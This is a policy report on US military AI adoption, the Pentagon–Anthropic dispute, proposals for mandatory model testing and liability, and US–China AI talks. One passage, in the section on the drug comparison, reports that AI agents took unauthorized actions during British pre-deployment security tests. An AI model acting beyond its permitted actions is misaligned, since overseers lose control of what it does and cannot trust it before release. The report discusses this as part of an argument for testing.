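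Ewbank warns that agencies could soon become irrelevant if they fail to master AI, and says they must also protect their own systems from tampering. She calls reaching artificial general intelligence first a national security imperative because, she argues, it would ensure that AI develops in line with democratic values. Like Manuel, she infers from a technological lead that AI will reflect those values, but she offers no evidence for this.

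### GenAI.mil and the Iran war

Slow buying is no longer an obstacle everywhere. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service, brought commercial models to the forces without years of delay. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and more than a million people used it in its first 30 days, according to the notes for a No Priors podcast with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. That is a large share of the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff. But the figure includes anyone who tried the service once, and doesn't show how many found it useful.

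*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer, describes the role of Maven, a Palantir targeting system, in the Iran war. An official said staff processed fewer than 100 targets a day before they had software to recognize objects in images, 1,000 with that software, and 5,000 after Anthropic's Claude was added.

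American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed that many in under three days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because not every processed target is worth hitting, but they suggest something other than target processing limited the campaign, such as aircraft, munitions or the time commanders needed to decide. Steckler concludes that AI made the strikes faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success.

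Maven also shows how a new model can avoid the long wait for money. The system dates from 2017, so it already had users and funding when Claude was added. A large company with an existing contract can add a better model this way, an option the imagined maintenance startup doesn't have. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counts more than $5.8 billion earmarked for the defense work of nine notable AI companies in the last fiscal year. Though large for nine companies, that sum is well under 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

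### Whether slow buying is still the main obstacle

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his test case. The last column below is an assessment of how much help faster buying would be with each of his examples.

| Barrier | Example | Would faster buying help? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that run on portable devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | No |
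| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with aging Shadow drones until 2025, although some units left the drones behind when they deployed | No |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator program promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds | Yes |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone to pay for a better one | A little |
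| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | A little |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after the contract but needed six more years to win clearance for operations | No |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain facing Houthi attacks postponed an AI update, unsure about using it in combat | No |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | No |

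Procurement is the main problem in only one row of the table, though an important one. Replicator had no budget line of its own and drew on the services' existing funds. Two officials told Steckler that this also tied it to the services' existing contracts, which were slower than the alternatives. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 article published by the Army War College, also argues that American acquisition can't keep up with how fast China and Russia adapt.

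The Pentagon has tried to fix this by abolishing its slow system for approving requirements and giving single executives control over groups of related programs. Michael has also merged several innovation offices and cut the list of critical technologies from 14 to six, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*. According to GovConWire, he told an audience that DIU can now take a startup to its first prototype, a second program can help it grow, and a third office can lend it money for production. The small company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract through the second program in summer 2025, and its attack drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

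Money and contracts can't give the Pentagon people who know how to use the AI it buys. The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025. Steckler also reports that graduates of an Army AI scholarship have been promoted less often than soldiers in general, which gives ambitious officers a reason to avoid it. At *Cracking the Code*, a 2025 Aspen Security Forum panel, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said that too few people had thought about how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might help in combat.

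The 2024 diagnosis therefore remains right for new companies and for drones, which have to be manufactured in large numbers. For chatbots and analysis software from established suppliers, access is no longer the main difficulty. Soldiers and analysts need to know when these programs are likely to be wrong, which takes testing and practice. Beck and Plumb had already named daily practice as the next major step.

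### Speed and oversight

An obvious objection to faster buying is that it removes checks along with delays. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy put CDAO in charge of "eliminating blockers", meaning any policy or other barrier to trying out and fielding AI. That could include safety rules as well as needless paperwork. In May 2025 the Pentagon also ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff and 80% to the budget of its testing office.

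Faster tools also create more work for human reviewers. If an officer spends ten minutes checking each target, 100 targets take about 17 hours. Checking 5,000 a day would take more than 830 hours, or over 100 eight-hour shifts. Commanders must then find many more reviewers or accept shorter checks. Steckler notes that the military is investigating an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 175 children and teachers. He doesn't attribute the strike to AI, but it shows how many people can die when a target is wrong.

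Advocates of faster adoption respond that delay also kills people. Hundreds of American troops died in Iraq and Afghanistan because of years of delay in supplying mine-resistant vehicles. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and its soldiers stop using systems that fail.

This is convincing for a cheap drone that a pilot controls, since a failure is obvious and wastes only one drone. It is much weaker for targeting software, whose mistakes may go unnoticed until after a strike. Steckler would match testing to the risk, with field trials for simple equipment and thorough evaluation for complex systems. He would also expand the testing staff and hire specialists to attack the Pentagon's own AI with the tricks an enemy would use. These steps are compatible with faster contracts but not with the 2025 cuts.

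### The dispute with Anthropic

Commercial AI also gives private companies some say over military operations. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the company refused. The Pentagon then labeled it a supply-chain risk. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, the government had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American company. Anthropic sued. By early March the dispute was the subject of a full program on public radio, WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026).

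There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove elected leaders but not a company's managers, so those leaders should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. A commander also can't plan around a tool that its maker may withhold. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a company has less reason to sell to the government if it can't refuse a use. The label is harder to defend, because it implies that Claude was a danger to military systems even though it was helping to process targets in Iran.

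OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, and both faced criticism and resignations. The Pentagon could find other suppliers, but their staff may object as well. OpenAI's contract also provides its models only through the cloud, and an enemy could cut that connection in a war. The Pentagon could avoid both problems by running open-weight models on its own machines, but the best of those are Chinese.

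The open interfaces and government-owned data that Beck and Plumb recommended would make it easier to replace a supplier. But a new model makes different mistakes, so it would still need its own tests before anyone relied on it for targeting.

Manuel made her October 2024 statement before the dispute, and it doesn't show which side she would take. She said the US government should set guardrails, which suggests that she wouldn't want a company's terms of service to be the main limit on military AI. But it also implies that the government should write its own limits, which it doesn't do by demanding that a supplier drop its restrictions.

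## Military dangers, deterrence and the safeguards she proposes

Manuel's two main proposed safeguards against the military dangers of AI are a legal requirement to test the largest models and steady US contact with China while the two countries compete. By December 2026, the US government had done more about contact with China than about testing. Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but American companies still submitted their models for government testing voluntarily.

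### The dangers she names

Manuel told The Washington Times in January 2025 that AI can be "extraordinarily dangerous" in certain areas of national security. The automated digest of her episode of Possible lists three such dangers: cyberattacks that use AI, chemical or biological weapons made with AI's help, and autonomous weapons that escalate a conflict.

In July 2026 she stressed the first, warning of "extreme cyberwarfare enabled by AI", according to CISAC. That spring Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public. The company's internal tests had shown that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software throughout the digital economy, as AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* recounts. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has similar capabilities or will within a year.

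Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, which consulted seven former officials and security experts, warns that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by speeding up and multiplying the tools adversaries already have.

### How each danger could weaken deterrence

In symbols, a threat of retaliation deters an attacker when:

*p* × *C* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and hits back, *C* is the harm that retaliation does to the attacker, and *B* is the benefit of the attack. Suppose *B* is 10 and *C* is 50. If *p* is 90%, the attacker expects to lose 45 and has good reason to hold back. If *p* falls to 15%, the expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the benefit, so the attacker gains by attacking.

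AI could lower *p* for cyberattacks. Investigators often recognize hackers by their habits, such as the code they reuse or the hours they work. An AI agent can write new code for every attack, and thousands of unrelated people can run the same open-weight model. But governments also identify attackers through spies and intercepted messages, and new code doesn't prevent that.

Blaming the wrong attacker is also becoming more dangerous. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone* that AI-enabled cyber operations now rival physical weapons. A government that has suffered that much damage will be under pressure to retaliate before it is sure who was responsible. The link from attribution to deterrence is this report's inference, and Manuel is not on record as arguing it. The worry she has voiced, in the book chapter with Singh and Paine, is that a minor digital clash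 could escalate.

Biological weapons raise a different problem, because a small group may have no territory or government to retaliate against. Manuel comes closer to drawing this link herself, since the show notes for her podcast episode mention bioterrorism. An expert interviewed by Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, argues that more kinds of people could attempt an attack as AI agents complete more of the laboratory work on their own. Threats won't stop someone who expects to die, so governments have to keep the means out of reach. Biological weapons are therefore the best argument for testing models before release.

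According to the digest, Manuel directly links autonomous weapons to escalation. The usual explanation for this link is speed. In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre compares the risk to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices plunged within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically stopped trading in one key contract for five seconds. No equivalent authority can pause fighting between two armies. Leaders usually signal restraint by waiting, as John F. Kennedy did when he blockaded Cuba in 1962 instead of bombing it, and weapons that return fire within seconds could remove that option.

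Unmanned weapons can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The danger of escalation comes more from letting a weapon fire without human approval than from the absence of a pilot.

### What she would test, and why only that

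Manuel argued for testing in a Financial Times op-ed, *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, which also appears in the 2024 Aspen collection. She compares AI to medicine. In the 19th century, charlatans sold unsafe drugs that killed thousands of people, and the United States and Europe gradually responded with laws and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). New drugs must now be thoroughly tested for safety and efficacy before they are sold, and she asks why AI should be any different. She accepts the AI Now Institute's point that an "FDA for AI" may be a blunt metaphor, but still wants governments to make safety testing mandatory.

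The duty she proposes would apply to the "largest models". Size is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A threshold based on size would need regular revision or a second trigger based on what a model can do.

The op-ed concerns "severe national security risks", and the podcast digest calls the testing she wants "focused". These descriptions and her list of dangers suggest tests of whether AI can help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, but not tests for problems such as bias or misinformation. Such tests would mostly miss her third danger, which depends on how armed forces connect AI to weapons.

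Her choice of tester also has to be inferred. Government bodies such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI are the likeliest candidates, because the podcast had a segment on the helpfulness of AI safety institutes. The drug comparison implies that a model that failed would stay off the market until its developer had fixed it.

The testing she proposes is compatible with her wish for the United States to run faster because it is "limited". The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in ten months, after years of trials. A ten-month wait could use up America's lead over DeepSeek, which CAISI had put at about eight months. Testing a few models for a few dangers over a few weeks would use up much less of that lead, especially since companies could keep developing their next models in the meantime.

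### Where the drug comparison breaks down

AEI objects that "AI models are not drugs", and the two do differ. A drug is a fixed substance that a company sells for stated uses. Developers update a model repeatedly, and customers connect it to tools that can give it new abilities, so a test result can go out of date even if the product's name stays the same. An unsafe drug also mainly harms the people who take it, while a model that helps to make a weapon harms people who never used it. Testers therefore have to imagine what a determined criminal would try, which a clinical trial doesn't require.

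The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* explains that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to approve it, and that the agency's power comes from controlling access to the market. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody can add up their benefits the way a trial measures whether a drug lowers blood pressure.

Manuel could answer this objection by dropping efficacy from her comparison with the FDA. Congress first required companies to show that drugs were safe before selling them in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. It didn't require proof of efficacy until 1962. A limited test for AI would resemble the 1938 law much more than the modern system.

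A gateway to the market also comes too late for some dangers. During British cybersecurity tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the incidents show that a capable model can cause trouble before anyone buys it. A thief could also steal a model from its developer and use it without its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes such theft as a strategic risk as well as a corporate one.

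Other critics worry about the regulator. The Committee for Justice calls drug approval expensive, slow and centralized, and says it manages uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an equivalent for AI would probably punish companies that are out of political favor. A short list of tests with published pass marks would leave officials less room for favoritism than a general power to judge whether a model is safe, which is another reason to keep the testing limited.

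### Why testing may need liability

Testing and approval may not be enough, even if both work perfectly. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model an economy in which nobody knows in advance how much harm an algorithm will do to outsiders. They find that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval produces the best outcome for society, but that combining mandatory testing with developer liability comes close when tests are cheap.

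An example with invented numbers helps to explain why. Suppose a company can build a cautious model that earns $100 million and does $20 million of expected harm to outsiders, or a bolder one that earns $130 million and does $90 million of expected harm. Society gains $80 million from the cautious model and only $40 million from the bolder one. If the regulator blocks only models with more than $100 million of expected harm, both are allowed and the company builds the bolder one. If the company must pay for the harm, it builds the cautious one.

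Liability isn't enough on its own either, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million because it can lose at most $50 billion. Liability therefore gives it far too little reason to guard against the worst disasters, which are the ones Manuel wants tests to catch.

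The result is a useful correction to any plan that relies on testing alone, but it only partly applies to the dangers she describes. A victim who can't tell who carried out a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model helped, and an American court may have little power over a Chinese developer. Better records would help with the first problem. The AI Now Institute argues in *FDA for AI* (2024) that requiring companies to document their work would make it easier to enforce the law after something goes wrong.

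### American testing as of December 2026

No federal law requires AI companies to have their models tested before release. CAISI reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on frontier models, and the Cato Institute notes that its text rules out reading it as a licensing regime. The order's tests are narrow, as Manuel would want. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a personal blog post, describes classified tests of hacking ability under the National Security Agency and a voluntary channel for developers to consult the government before release.

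According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), the annual defense law requires the Pentagon to set up a team that will create a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. This requirement doesn't affect companies that don't sell to the Pentagon.

The newest commitments are voluntary too. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The auditors will be in place before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are due a month later. An audit of those controls doesn't show whether a company's model can help someone make a weapon. Auditors also depend on the companies for their fees. The AI Now Institute warns of a similar problem with regulators, whose funding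 can leave them beholden to industry.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that even when review is voluntary, the White House can control releases through executive orders and export rules, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models. Third Way calls this ad hoc governance and wants a mandatory review instead, but considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. The ad hoc controls strengthen Manuel's case, because if the government is going to block models anyway, developers would be better off knowing in advance what test their models must pass.

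She would need Congress to make such vetting compulsory, however. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a conversation with Lawfare that the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a more limited first step, which is to make federal reviews a condition of government contracts. The reviews would check whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, concerns similar to those on Manuel's list, but the rule wouldn't apply to developers that don't want to sell to the government.

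### Talking to China while competing with it

If only American companies must test their models, Chinese companies save time and a terrorist can use a Chinese model instead. Manuel's second safeguard, talks with China, could ease both problems. She told The Washington Times that she hoped Trump would talk to Xi Jinping "early and often" and have his cabinet hold constructive conversations with the Chinese, which needn't mean agreeing with them or giving in.

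Her reasoning is that a model that helps terrorists make a weapon endangers both the United States and China, wherever its developer is based, so it doesn't depend on goodwill. Singer (2026) also argues this in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, and thinks the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other.

On the podcast she also supported Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. Because participants don't speak for their governments, they can try out ideas that an official couldn't raise without seeming to make an offer, though they also can't commit their governments to anything. According to the digest, she values such talks as a way to build trust while relations are strained. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that think tanks and universities in both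 countries already run an informal network of these talks on AI.

A cyber treaty would be more ambitious, and the standard objection is that nobody could verify it. During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos and inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles. But a hacking tool is code, which its owner can copy and hide, and can also use to test its own defenses. The podcast spent about two and a half minutes on how to make a cyber treaty work, but the show notes don't summarize her answer.

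One possible answer is to restrict what countries do rather than what they possess, for example by banning attacks on hospitals or on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The victim would at least know that a violation had happened. The United States and China tried something similar in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed not to hack for trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A ban on conduct therefore still faces the attribution problem and lasts only as long as both sides find it useful.

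Official talks in 2026 have sought less than a treaty. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. Before the leaders met again in Washington in September, Palmer (2026), in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, predicted that they would find no common ground because they had fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it.

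The September meeting went somewhat better than that. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That last step is the most relevant to Manuel's fear of escalation. But Palmer was right about the limits. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

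In November, before a third meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If both countries adopted similar tests, mandatory testing would put American companies at less of a disadvantage.

The incident channel was still vague a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Those details matter because a hotline works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs, and Beijing declined.
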